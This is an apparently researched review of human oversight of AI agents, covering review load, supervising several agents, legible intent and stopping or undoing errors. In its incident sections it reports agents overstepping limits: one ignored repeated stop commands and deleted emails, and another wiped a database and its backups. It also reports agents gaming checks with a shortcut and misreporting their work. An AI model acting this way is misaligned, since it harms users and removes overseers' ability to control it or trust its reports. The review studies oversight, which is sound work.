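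A reviewer with only two hours could read a third of the change at the recommended rate, or all of it three times as fast. Suppose careful reading catches half of the defects in the code being read, and defects are spread evenly. Reading a third carefully then catches about 17% of all defects, so skimming everything is better only if it catches more than that. If the reviewer can pick out a third that contains 60% of the defects, reading it carefully catches 30% of the total.

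### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this problem across a mid-sized business software company, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had unlimited use of AI coding tools, first mainly Cursor and later Claude Code.

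Active developers at one company submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

Most of these changes were much shorter than 1,200 lines. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and 61 lines take about 18 minutes to read at the recommended 200 lines an hour. But the average developer's monthly output grew from 5,246 changed lines to 12,505. Reading all of them at that rate would take 63 hours a month, up from 26, although some of those lines probably need little reading.

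People reviewed more pull requests in total but a smaller share of them. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
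| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, while pull requests that no other person had reviewed rose ninefold. Automated reviewers checked many of the pull requests that people did not, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

An approval without a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code, because someone who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may also approve without commenting. But a reviewer with twice as many requests probably can't read each one as carefully as before, unless they spend much more time on reviews.

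The study measured how long pull requests waited, not how long people spent reading them. After the goal was announced, AI-authored requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments. Reviewers may have examined them more closely, or the requests may have been more complicated in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

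Among the company's pull requests that a human reviewed with comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from the first saved edit to the merge before volume grew, 114 hours at the peak and around 73 hours in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, waiting times fell again in 2026, mainly because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

### Two ways to read a flat revert rate

The company merged 91% of pull requests at first and 85% later. He and colleagues describe this as essentially flat, though the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and it didn't rise when individual developers started using AI.

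This could mean that lighter human review did no harm. Automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch, or the dropped human reviews may never have caught many. If the company had merged many more changes with obvious errors, developers would probably have reverted more of them.

But the revert rate can also stay flat while undiscovered errors increase, as in the earlier example of two projects that both reverted 1% of their changes. The company now handles 310 changes for every 100 it handled before, so if lighter review raised the number of undiscovered errors from three to seven per 100 changes, the total would rise from three to about 22.

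The growth in bug fixes is compatible with this second reading. The researchers estimate that developers using AI as heavily as they did in April 2026 produce 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as they would without it, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones introduced by AI. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, the developer responsible for it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to add a feature, but the data didn't show whether a fix involved the same files as the change.

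He and colleagues found evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out problems that don't show up in reverts and quick fixes. The company was also unusually well suited to AI coding, with generous budgets and many new projects.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but less uniform pattern in 224 organizations that develop AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The median gap in review rates between these and AI-assisted requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for much of it.

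The paper reports a much lower review rate for "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents. Their rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% when the analysis included only projects active throughout. But it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers detected AI use in any pull request, so these developers' work already got less review before they had agents.

### Supervising several agents at once

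Several agents can produce more code than one, but the user has to divide their attention among them. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports interviews with 14 researchers, developers and managers at one research organization about how they coordinate parallel coding sessions. Ten of them had run several sessions at once more than 30 times. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) examines how experienced developers supervised agents during a 40-minute session on coding tasks they brought themselves. Such studies can describe how people divide their attention, but not how many errors they miss while looking elsewhere.

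In the first Magentic-UI study, participants supervised three web tasks at once, and many of the final results were wrong. But no one supervised the same tasks one at a time, so the study can't show how many errors people missed because their attention was divided.

Robotics researchers worked on a similar problem in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many robots one person can operate, which they call fan-out. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time, *IT*, is roughly how long the person needs to deal with it before they can leave it again. Then

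$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose a coding agent can work for 12 minutes before it needs input from its user, who then takes three minutes to check its work and give it a new instruction. The user can supervise 12 / 3 + 1 = 5 agents. The "plus one" is the agent the user is checking and instructing while the other four work. After three minutes with each of those four, the user returns to the first agent just as its 12 minutes are up.

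The calculation assumes that adding agents doesn't make each check take longer. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides interaction time into deciding which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. If checking an agent takes four minutes instead of three because the user is keeping track of five, fan-out falls to 12 / 4 + 1 = 4.

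Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots could keep going by themselves, but people using the robots intervened sooner. Users often saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it before it got stuck. They also set shorter goals for robots they didn't trust to handle small problems. Someone supervising a coding agent may likewise check it after five minutes even if it could work alone for 12.

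### When one agent needs more time than planned

An unexpected error upsets this schedule. Suppose the user of the five agents finds that one has edited the wrong files, and needs 18 minutes to repair the damage instead of the usual three. The other four agents finish their 12 minutes of work on time, but the user gets to each of them 15 minutes late. If they stop and wait, they lose an hour of work in total. If they continue without guidance, each could build on a mistake for 15 minutes, or about 70 actions at the browser agent's speed.

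The user could allow for such errors by including them in the average checking time. If one check in ten takes 18 minutes and the rest take three, the average is 4.5 minutes and fan-out is about 3.7, so the user should run three agents instead of five. But the fan-out formula covers only the average, and even three agents can need help at the same moment. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) distinguishes the average demand on an operator's attention from simultaneous demands, which create bottlenecks.

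Silent defects are also a problem because the user doesn't know that the agent needs attention. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can move quickly toward its target while entering a dead end. In their simplest example, the robot stops when it hits an obstacle, so the user knows to step in. But a coding agent that has misunderstood its instructions may keep writing code and reporting progress, so the user has no reason to return early.

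The delay then depends on how many other agents the user has to visit first. Suppose the user spends three minutes with each agent in turn, and an error that starts while the user is elsewhere can be corrected only within four minutes. If the error is equally likely to start at any moment of the user's absence, the chance that the user returns in time is:

| Agents | Time away from each agent | User returns within four minutes |
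|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 minutes | 100% |
| 3 | 6 minutes | 67% |
| 4 | 9 minutes | 44% |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 33% |

Five agents is the ideal number under the fan-out formula, because the user has no idle time and no agent has to wait. But with five agents, two out of three such errors become irreversible before the user looks. The user also needs time to recognize the error and stop the agent, so the real chance of preventing irreversible damage would be less than one in three.

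## Whether readable intent shortens the time to intervene

Readable intent is any display or behavior that lets a user tell what an agent is about to do or what it is aiming for. If it reveals a wrong aim before the agent acts on it, the user should be able to stop the agent sooner.

In the earlier example of the non-refundable museum tickets, the user stopped the agent five seconds too late. If the agent had displayed "Sunday 15 November" 15 seconds sooner, before it selected the date, the user would have stopped it with ten seconds to spare. This assumes that people act on a stated intention as quickly as on a visible mistake.

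### Guessing the goal of a moving hand

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gives a precise version of readable intent, which it calls legibility. A robot's motion is legible if observers who don't know its goal can infer it quickly and confidently. This differs from predictable motion, which matches what observers expect when they already know the goal.

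Suppose two cups are side by side and a robot reaches for the one on the right. The direct path is predictable, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either cup. If the hand swings out to the right first, the path is longer and less predictable, but an observer can tell almost at once which cup the robot is reaching for.

To plan such a path, the robot needs a model of how the observer guesses. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect efficient movement. A goal then becomes less likely the more roundabout the path so far would be as a way of reaching it. In simplified form,

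$$P(G\mid\text{path so far})\;\propto\;P(G)\times e^{-\text{detour}(G)}$$

Here *P*(*G*) is the probability the observer gave goal *G* at the start. The detour is the cost of the path so far plus the lowest cost of continuing to *G*, minus the lowest cost of going from the start to *G*. If both cups are equally likely at first, and the path so far is a detour of 0.2 units for the right cup and 1.2 for the left, the probability of the right cup is 73%. When the difference between the detours reaches 3 units, that probability is 95%.

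The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, *G*\*, over the whole movement and gives the early part more weight:

$$\text{legibility}=\frac{\int_0^T P(G^*\mid\text{path up to }t)\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

*T* is the duration of the movement, so the weight *T* − *t* falls steadily to zero. A path that reveals the goal only at the end scores poorly, even if the observer is certain of the goal by then.

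In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa found that exaggerating a robot's movement helped novices recognize its intent up to a point, but further exaggeration confused them and made them less confident about that intent. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how far the robot's path could stray from what people expect.

The score also depends on a correct model of the observer, because a programmer and a museum visitor may draw different conclusions from the same sequence of commands. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies legibility to plans instead of movements and argues that the planner has to judge its plan from the viewpoint of an observer whose beliefs about the planner may be wrong.

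### Two goals and three actions

The calculation also works for software. Suppose a user asks an agent to move old invoices to an archive, but the agent has misunderstood and is going to delete them. Before touching the files, it takes three harmless actions. The table gives invented probabilities of seeing each action under each goal:

| Action | If archiving | If deleting |
|---|---|---|
| List the invoices by date | 60% | 60% |
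| Check which programs still use them | 20% | 40% |
| Check for permission to delete | 5% | 45% |

Listing the files reveals nothing. The second action is twice as likely if the agent is going to delete the files, and the third is nine times as likely. An observer who starts at even odds multiplies them by 1, 2 and 9 as the actions appear. The agent could take the actions in this order or in reverse:

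| Probability that the agent will delete the files | Permission check last | Permission check first |
|---|---|---|
| After one action | 50% | 90% |
| After two actions | 67% | 95% |
| After three actions | 95% | 95% |
| Legibility score (weights 3, 2, 1) | 0.63 | 0.92 |

The observer ends up equally sure whether or not the permission check comes first, but if it does, a user who intervenes at 90% confidence can stop the agent two actions earlier. At the browser agent's speed, two actions take about 25 seconds.

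But few users start at even odds after giving an agent a clear instruction. A user who starts out 95% sure that the agent will archive the invoices is only 32% sure it will delete them after seeing the permission check, and 49% sure after all three actions. This user does not reach 90% in either order before the agent deletes the files. The more a user trusts an agent, the stronger the evidence of a wrong goal has to be, and small hints in its behavior may not be enough.

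An agent that works in software can also display its next action, such as "Next: delete 212 invoices". This is much stronger evidence of the agent's intent than a permission check, provided the display matches what the agent will do.

### Knowing sooner and stopping sooner

People can predict a robot's movements much faster when they can see what it plans to do. *EVE* (2024) describes an experiment by Rosen and colleagues in which people wore a headset that drew a robot arm's planned positions over their view of the room. With the headset, they identified where the arm would move in 62% less time and with 16% higher accuracy than with alternatives, which included a flat screen and no display.

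Participants in that experiment had to work out where the robot was going, not decide whether to stop it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that earlier studies showed that legible motion conveys intent better, but largely did not explore how it affects the feedback people give the robot.

*Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly people intervened. The robot had two arms and a screen for a face, and a large language model turned spoken requests into actions. In both conditions, the robot turned its head and eyes toward the object it was about to use. In one condition, its pupils also showed a mirror image of that object, so an observer could see which object it was looking at, such as the red plate.

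The 33 participants asked the robot to put a can or a bottle on one of two plates and said "stop" if it made a mistake. Each person saw three actions in each condition. The robot did one correctly, picked up the wrong object in another, and picked up the right object but chose the wrong plate in the third. The researchers caused the errors by prompting the model to misinterpret certain words, and they told participants nothing about the eyes.

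| Robot's error | Average stop, ordinary eyes | Average stop, mirror eyes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 5.52 s | 4.66 s | 0.86 s |
| Wrong plate | 15.76 s | 14.58 s | 1.18 s |

The gains were about 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations, and the overall effect of the mirror images was statistically significant. Since the ordinary eyes also turned toward the target, the experiment measured what the images added to an already visible gaze. Participants might have been slower with a robot that had no gaze.

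The possible gain is much larger than the average one. When the robot was going to use the wrong plate, its mirror eyes showed that plate well before its arm moved toward it. The fastest participant stopped the robot after 4.29 seconds when it had mirror eyes, but nobody stopped it before 14.09 seconds when it had ordinary eyes. According to the researchers, most participants seemed to notice the wrong plate in the eyes early but waited for the arm to confirm it.

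Their hesitation was reasonable because the robot might have glanced at the plate only to see what was on the table. So participants could infer a likely mistake several seconds before they were sure enough to act. The display shortened the delay before the first sign of a mistake but lengthened the time people took to judge it. The researchers expect people to stop the robot earlier once they get used to the eyes, but this 15-minute session couldn't test that.

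The degrees of freedom in the analysis imply 128 stop times for 132 planted errors. The paper doesn't explain the missing four, which may be errors that nobody stopped. The same figures suggest that the researchers treated each participant's four stop times as independent, even though they came from the same person. The paper also doesn't report how often participants stopped a correct action, so readers can't tell whether the mirror images also made people readier to say "stop".

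People who can see what a robot intends to do can also correct for its mistakes without stopping it. In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021), participants said that seeing where the robot planned to grasp an object let them move the object to allow for errors in the robot's aim. Some found the display distracting when the outline it drew didn't quite line up with the real object.

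Take-over requests sped up take-overs in automated cars, but they are only a rough comparison for displays of intent. A driver who gets a request knows to act, while someone who sees a display of intent still has to decide whether anything is wrong.

### When it pays to wait

Stopping an agent at the first sign of an error isn't always best, because agents correct many errors themselves. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs on websites and in office software. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The recovery rate ranged from 33% to 66%, depending on the model and the type of task.

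In one run, the agent was trying to enter a departure airport on an airline's website but clicked the browser's address bar and typed "SEA" there. It recognized the problem one step later and then reopened the airline's page to continue. A user who had stopped it right after it typed "SEA" would have saved little or no time.

Let *r* be the chance that the agent recovers, *D* the damage if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of interrupting it. If the user has only this one chance to step in, stopping is worthwhile when

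$$(1-r)\,D > I$$

If the agent has a 52% chance of recovering on its own, interrupting it is worthwhile only when the error would do at least about twice as much harm as the interruption. When interrupting takes 15 seconds, the user is better off letting the agent fix a typing error that would waste 20, but not waiting to see whether it will delete the invoices. The average recovery rate is also a poor guide to whether the agent will recover from a particular error. An agent that has picked the wrong goal may be much less likely to recover than one that has clicked the wrong field, because its actions can all succeed without moving it any closer to what the user wants.

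Duan and colleagues studied recorded runs without human supervisors, so they can't show whether people wait at the right moments. But their results mean that intervening faster on average isn't necessarily better. Experimenters also have to count how often users interrupt an agent that would have recovered.

### Reading an agent's plan

Agents that work in software can state their intentions in words. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) reports that existing products commonly show users the agent's thoughts, plans and actions, and some let users edit the plan before the agent starts.

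*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "legibility" for AI agents, but uses the word more broadly than roboticists do. An agent is legible in this sense if people can understand its planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. The document links legibility to accountability and investigations after an incident. An explanation can serve those purposes even if it comes too late to prevent harm.

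Few experiments have tested whether such displays speed up intervention, and a limited search found none that timed how soon people stopped a software agent with and without a display of its intent. The evidence is better on whether people can spot a mistake in a plan at all.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, now several generations old. The six simulated tasks included exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The agent first wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action before it ran, some could do both, and some could do neither.

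Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Averaging the published figures for participants who couldn't edit the plans gives 87% trust for both the flawed and the sound plans. If distrust counts as an objection, their detection and false-alarm rates were both 13%, so *d′* was about zero.

That result needs careful interpretation, because a plan's quality doesn't always determine whether it works. The flawed plan for a credit card payment led to the right result in 78% of cases when the agent worked alone, so trusting it wasn't unreasonable. But between 80% and 89% of these participants also trusted the currency plan, which never worked without editing. One participant who could edit the plans mostly left them alone because "they looked fine".

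Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. However, on average they improved only one of the three flawed plans and made all three sound ones worse. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when participants could edit the plan and the agent then executed it alone. Across all tasks, 54% of results were correct when participants could change nothing and 56% when they could change both the plan and the actions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

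The experiment shows that people may read a plan, trust it and even edit it without being able to tell whether it is sound. All participants saw the plans, so the experiment can't measure the effect of seeing one.

### A sound plan, badly carried out

The plan for the Japan trip was correct, and 81% of the participants who couldn't edit it trusted it. But when the agent worked alone, it usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only 6% of the results were correct.

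Sound plans often failed at this stage. In 235 of the 717 cases with a top-rated plan, the final result was wrong. In nearly half of these, the agent chose the right action but filled in a wrong detail, such as a date or an amount. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action.

An agent can reveal such errors by displaying each action before taking it. Participants who could check and change the actions got the Japan trip right in 23% of cases, almost four times as often as the agent alone. Most still ended up with the wrong trip, even though the program paused at every step to let them look.

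A plan may even distract people from errors in the steps below it. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong had 50 people check GPT-5's written solutions to short problems, presented in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error. Participants picked out the faulty step 57% of the time when the solution began with a plan, compared with 95% when the model just reasoned step by step. They also raised more false alarms with the plan (19% against 8%), but that difference could easily be chance because each format received at most 50 judgments.

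The planted errors were wrong calculations or wrong premises, so the plan gave readers little help in finding them. Each format also came from a different prompt, and the solutions differed in length and wording as well as structure. The plan-first format was still the most popular overall, which suggests that asking users which display they prefer is a poor way to find the most helpful one.

### A statement that doesn't match the action

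A display of intent can also be false. Lim and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the factors that determined its answer. Agents' reports about their own work can be wrong too. The lead agent in the X-ray experiment confirmed a setting even though a bug had kept it from taking effect.

In the invoice example, the value of a displayed intent depends heavily on how reliable it is. Suppose the user is again 95% sure that the agent will archive the files, and the agent displays "Next: delete". If the agent's statements match its real aim 99% of the time, the probability of deletion rises from 5% to 84%. If they match only 80% of the time, it rises to 17%, which is lower than after the permission check alone.

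A false reassurance is worse than no statement because it gives the user less reason to watch. For example, an agent might display "Next: archive" when it is about to delete the files. If a user who thought deletion had a 5% chance treats the agent's statements as 80% reliable, the message lowers that estimate to about 1%.

Designers can avoid some of this by basing the display on the requested action instead of the model's description of it. An agent's model may write "tidying up the invoices" just before it requests a delete command. If the harness shows the user the request and the files it would affect, the user can see that the command would delete them. But the request becomes available only shortly before the action, so this more accurate display leaves the user less time to intervene.

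### Confidence without better detection

Mirror eyes improved people's sense of understanding far more than their speed. Participants rated how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot's information processing at 4.9 on average with the mirror images and 3.42 without. That difference is well over one standard deviation, while the difference in stop times was about half a standard deviation or less.

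Greater confidence does no harm if people also understand more. But in the controlled Magentic-UI study, the new display didn't change how many errors people caught, and it made them more confident in the wrong results they accepted. Legible motion may carry a similar risk. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that legible motion improved both performance and trust in a physical task with a robot. The extra trust is deserved while the robot is right, but it could make people slower to object to a mistake.

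Fluent but flawed reasoning seems most persuasive when the flaw is an omission. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked people how much they agreed with and trusted flawed chains of reasoning by a language model. People missed the error and reported strong agreement or trust in 27.5% of cases with omissions, compared with 14.5% of cases with contradictions. Readers may fill in a missing step without noticing. If so, a plan that omits "check that the museum is open" would be riskier than one that states the wrong opening hours.

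Agreement and trust were also higher where people detected fewer errors, but this correlation doesn't show that trust made people miss errors, since people who overlook an error have no reason to distrust the answer.

### If the error is in the goal or the plan

Supporters of readable intent can reply that it shouldn't be expected to prevent many of these failures. A plan should help users catch errors in the plan, but they need another way to catch a wrong click.

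Two tasks in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment allow a direct test. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, although the agent could take only one action per step, so the agent left one out. The Japan plan was sound, but the agent carried it out badly. The share of correct results depended on what participants could change:

| Task | Nothing | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
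|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Japan trip (flawed execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The pattern supports the reply, because editing the plan helped only where the plan was wrong, and checking the actions helped only where the execution was wrong. The 48-person study of web agents is consistent with this, since plan-based strategies reduced the number of problematic actions more reliably than they helped users correct the rest.

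But the table also shows that the chance to edit a faulty plan helped little. Close to nine in ten participants who could see and edit the plan still got the currency task wrong. In the other two tasks with flawed plans, editing did not significantly improve the results.

The kind of flaw may explain part of this. A step to buy euros and then sell dollars sounds reasonable. It is wrong only because of a technical rule taught in the tutorial, so participants had to know how the agent worked to recognize the error. The errors in the *Mirror Eyes* experiment were much easier to recognize, because participants had just named the object and the plate themselves and only had to see that the robot was using a different one. Krüger and colleagues recorded a stop for nearly all of those errors.

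Displaying the goal should therefore be most useful when users can compare it with something they asked for, such as a date, a recipient or a folder. If the agent displays "Sunday 15 November" to someone who asked for Saturday the 14th, the user needs no technical knowledge to object. In *Mirror Eyes*, people intervened only about a second sooner on average, even when the error was this obvious, because they waited to see whether the robot would go through with it. A written statement is less ambiguous than a glance and might shorten that wait, but nobody seems to have measured this with a software agent.

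## From noticing a mistake to stopping and repairing it

Users who have recognized a mistake still have to decide to act and find a control that reaches the agent. The agent then has to obey, and someone has to contain or undo the damage.

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment repaired most of the silent defects they recognized, but the faulty program was open in an editor and didn't change unless they edited it. Chen and colleagues studied live websites, where the agent keeps acting, and found that more control didn't reliably lead to more successful intervention.

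### How 695 incidents went wrong

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified public reports of agent failures by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. They searched the 3,754 records in the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database as of June 17, 2026, by product name, tag and title, and found 950 candidates. After checking each one against its news sources, they kept 695. They dropped the other 255 because the system wasn't an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure didn't arise in an interaction with people.

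They checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 cases overall. None of the 23 needed a new category.

The researchers define agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that the user took part in each thing the system did, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning that the system took the lead. The high-autonomy group is closer to today's coding and web agents. Four of the taxonomy's twelve types of failure concern what happens after an error, and one incident can count under several:

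| What broke down | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The error was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or remedy the harm | 42 | 22 | 20 |

In the 114 low-autonomy cases that went unnoticed, the error was most often in a finished output that looked correct. Deloitte's A$440,000 report for an Australian government department contained invented references, which an outside academic found after publication. In the 25 low-autonomy cases where an intervention failed, the system most often carried on or got worse after the user objected. For example, users of the companion chatbot Replika reported that it continued its sexual advances after they had rejected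 them. Wang and colleagues don't count how many cases fit each description.

High-autonomy agents more often left people no time to stop them. A Cursor coding agent working for the company PocketOS deleted its live database and all the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token issued for managing web domains, which also allowed it to delete data. A person could press a button in that time, but probably couldn't work out what the agent was deleting and whether it should.

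The 54 cases out of 60 fit the idea that autonomous agents leave people less time to react. But the high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, when products and press coverage were different, and the researchers draw no conclusions from the group sizes.

Like other incident reports, these omit most cases in which someone stopped the agent in time, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. Suppose users of one product try to stop it 1,000 times and fail ten times, while users of another try 20 times and also fail ten times. If every failure is reported, each product has ten incidents, although stopping works 99% of the time with the first and 50% with the second. Dividing the 42 failed interventions by the 695 incidents doesn't give a failure rate either, because in many of the incidents nobody tried to stop the agent.

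### An agent that went on deleting email

In one of the 42 cases, the user was a specialist who noticed the problem as it happened. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini. She described what happened on X on February 23, 2026, and several news outlets quoted her posts. The order of events is clear from their accounts, but how long each step took is not.

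1. For weeks the agent handled a small test inbox well, and Yue came to trust it.
2. She connected it to her much larger main inbox. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to".
3. Yue believes that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for new material, and that her instruction was lost in the process.
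4. The agent began deleting emails.
5. Yue told it to stop from her phone, repeatedly. As Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* recounts, it ignored her.
6. She ran to the Mac mini. In a message to the agent that IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes, she wrote that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".
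7. The agent replied that it had violated her instruction and that it wouldn't happen again.

TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were lost, and Wang and colleagues describe the loss as irreversible. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete emails, so the extent of the damage is less certain than the failure to stop it.

Yue recognized the mistake and apparently didn't hesitate to act, but the control she had at hand didn't work. Compaction could explain why the agent lost her original instruction, but not why it ignored messages she had just sent. Typing "stop" works only if the agent reads the message and acts on it, whereas killing its processes doesn't depend on the agent's response.

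To use invented numbers, suppose the agent deleted one email per second. If the first "stop" had worked after 20 seconds, Yue would have lost 20 emails. If it failed and she needed three more minutes to reach the computer, she would have lost 200. So a stop control in the next room can be much worse than one on the phone, even if both work.

Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so by some means other than the interface they had used to give instructions. In one case, an Amazon Alexa started playing loud music at 2 a.m. in an apartment in Germany. Its owner was away and couldn't stop it from his phone, so the neighbors called the police, who went in and unplugged it.

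### Which failures users find easy to notice

Yue easily noticed what her agent was doing, but experienced users expect many serious failures to be less obvious. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, most of which discuss coding tools or language models. They used a language model to help find 4,367 posts that described an agent failing its user, and sorted these failures into 23 categories.

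They then recruited 73 people who often delegate tasks to agents. Each participant read five short scenarios illustrating different categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

Participants tended to expect the types of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control the most severe, at 4.24 out of 5, and expected it to be hard to notice. Taking a consequential action without asking and falsely reporting what the agent had done were among the other failures they considered both serious and hard to notice. Flattery and excessive agreement are easier to see because they appear in the agent's reply. Most participants who rated these two had experienced them (13 of 16 and 15 of 17, respectively).

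These are opinions about written scenarios, so they don't show how many failures people catch. Participants may also have judged some failures to be serious because they seemed hidden. Five of 17 participants said they had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, but some of the other 12 may have experienced it without noticing.

### What users do afterwards

One participant in the same study said they compared the files before and after the agent's work, discarded all its changes and made the small fix by hand. Another stopped the agent from expanding a task and left its overcomplicated change out of the project. They rated these failures "slightly serious" and "not at all serious", and both said they were likely to delegate again. Severity ratings may therefore understate how much work a recovery takes.

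For the longer term, participants most often proposed changing their instructions to the agent (36% of the measures they described). They tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it had exceeded its authority, and to check its next results themselves after it had misreported its work.

New instructions won't help when an agent ignores instructions, which was the second most common failure in the Reddit posts, at 13% of the 6,623 instances. Yue's rule about waiting was also an instruction, and the agent lost track of it. If she had given the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it, the agent could not have deleted anything even after losing track of the rule.

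Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting permissions than those who had experienced one. Mittal and colleagues consider the second group's choices more pragmatic. Restricting permissions can also prevent useful work, since an agent that can't delete email can't clear out an inbox when its user wants it to.

### What timely intervention takes in a biology laboratory

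Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that users can intervene in time only if they know enough about the agent, see enough of what it is doing and have enough control over it. They base this argument partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary laboratory tasks. The research institute Data & Society published the fieldwork.

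In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds, then average across flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automated check.

For instance, if three flies move at 8, 10 and 12 millimeters per second, their average is 10. An agent that picks the middle fly also reports 10, but it would have reported 8 or 12 if it had picked another. Nothing in the result would prompt a user to intervene. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer, and they had to know the correct method to see that it was wrong. In the Magentic-UI studies, by contrast, a reasonable-looking process reassured people about wrong answers.

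Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher first looked at a plot with one line for the left front leg and one for the right. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't do this, something has already gone wrong, and a scientist can see it at a glance before the agent labels anything. Correcting the error then avoids having to redo the labels and everything calculated from them.

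Some errors don't show up in such a plot. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs without an error message, and the curves still look plausible.

The team examined the agents' runs only afterwards. The fieldwork therefore supports the argument about what timely intervention would require, but it doesn't show how often scientists intervene in time.

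### Stopping, correcting and undoing

In the earlier invoice example, the user wanted the agent to archive 212 files, but it deleted them. Suppose the user notices after 80 deletions. The three possible responses have different effects:

| Response | The 80 deleted invoices | The other 132 | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Still deleted | Stay where they are | A control that reaches the running agent |
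| Correct it ("archive, don't delete") | Still deleted | Archived | The agent understanding and following the new instruction |
| Undo the deletions | Restored | Still at risk if the agent is running | A copy that the agent hasn't destroyed |

The user probably needs all three, starting with stopping the agent, because an agent that is still running could delete the restored files again. Correcting an agent without stopping it saves time if the mistake is minor but is risky when each further action does harm.

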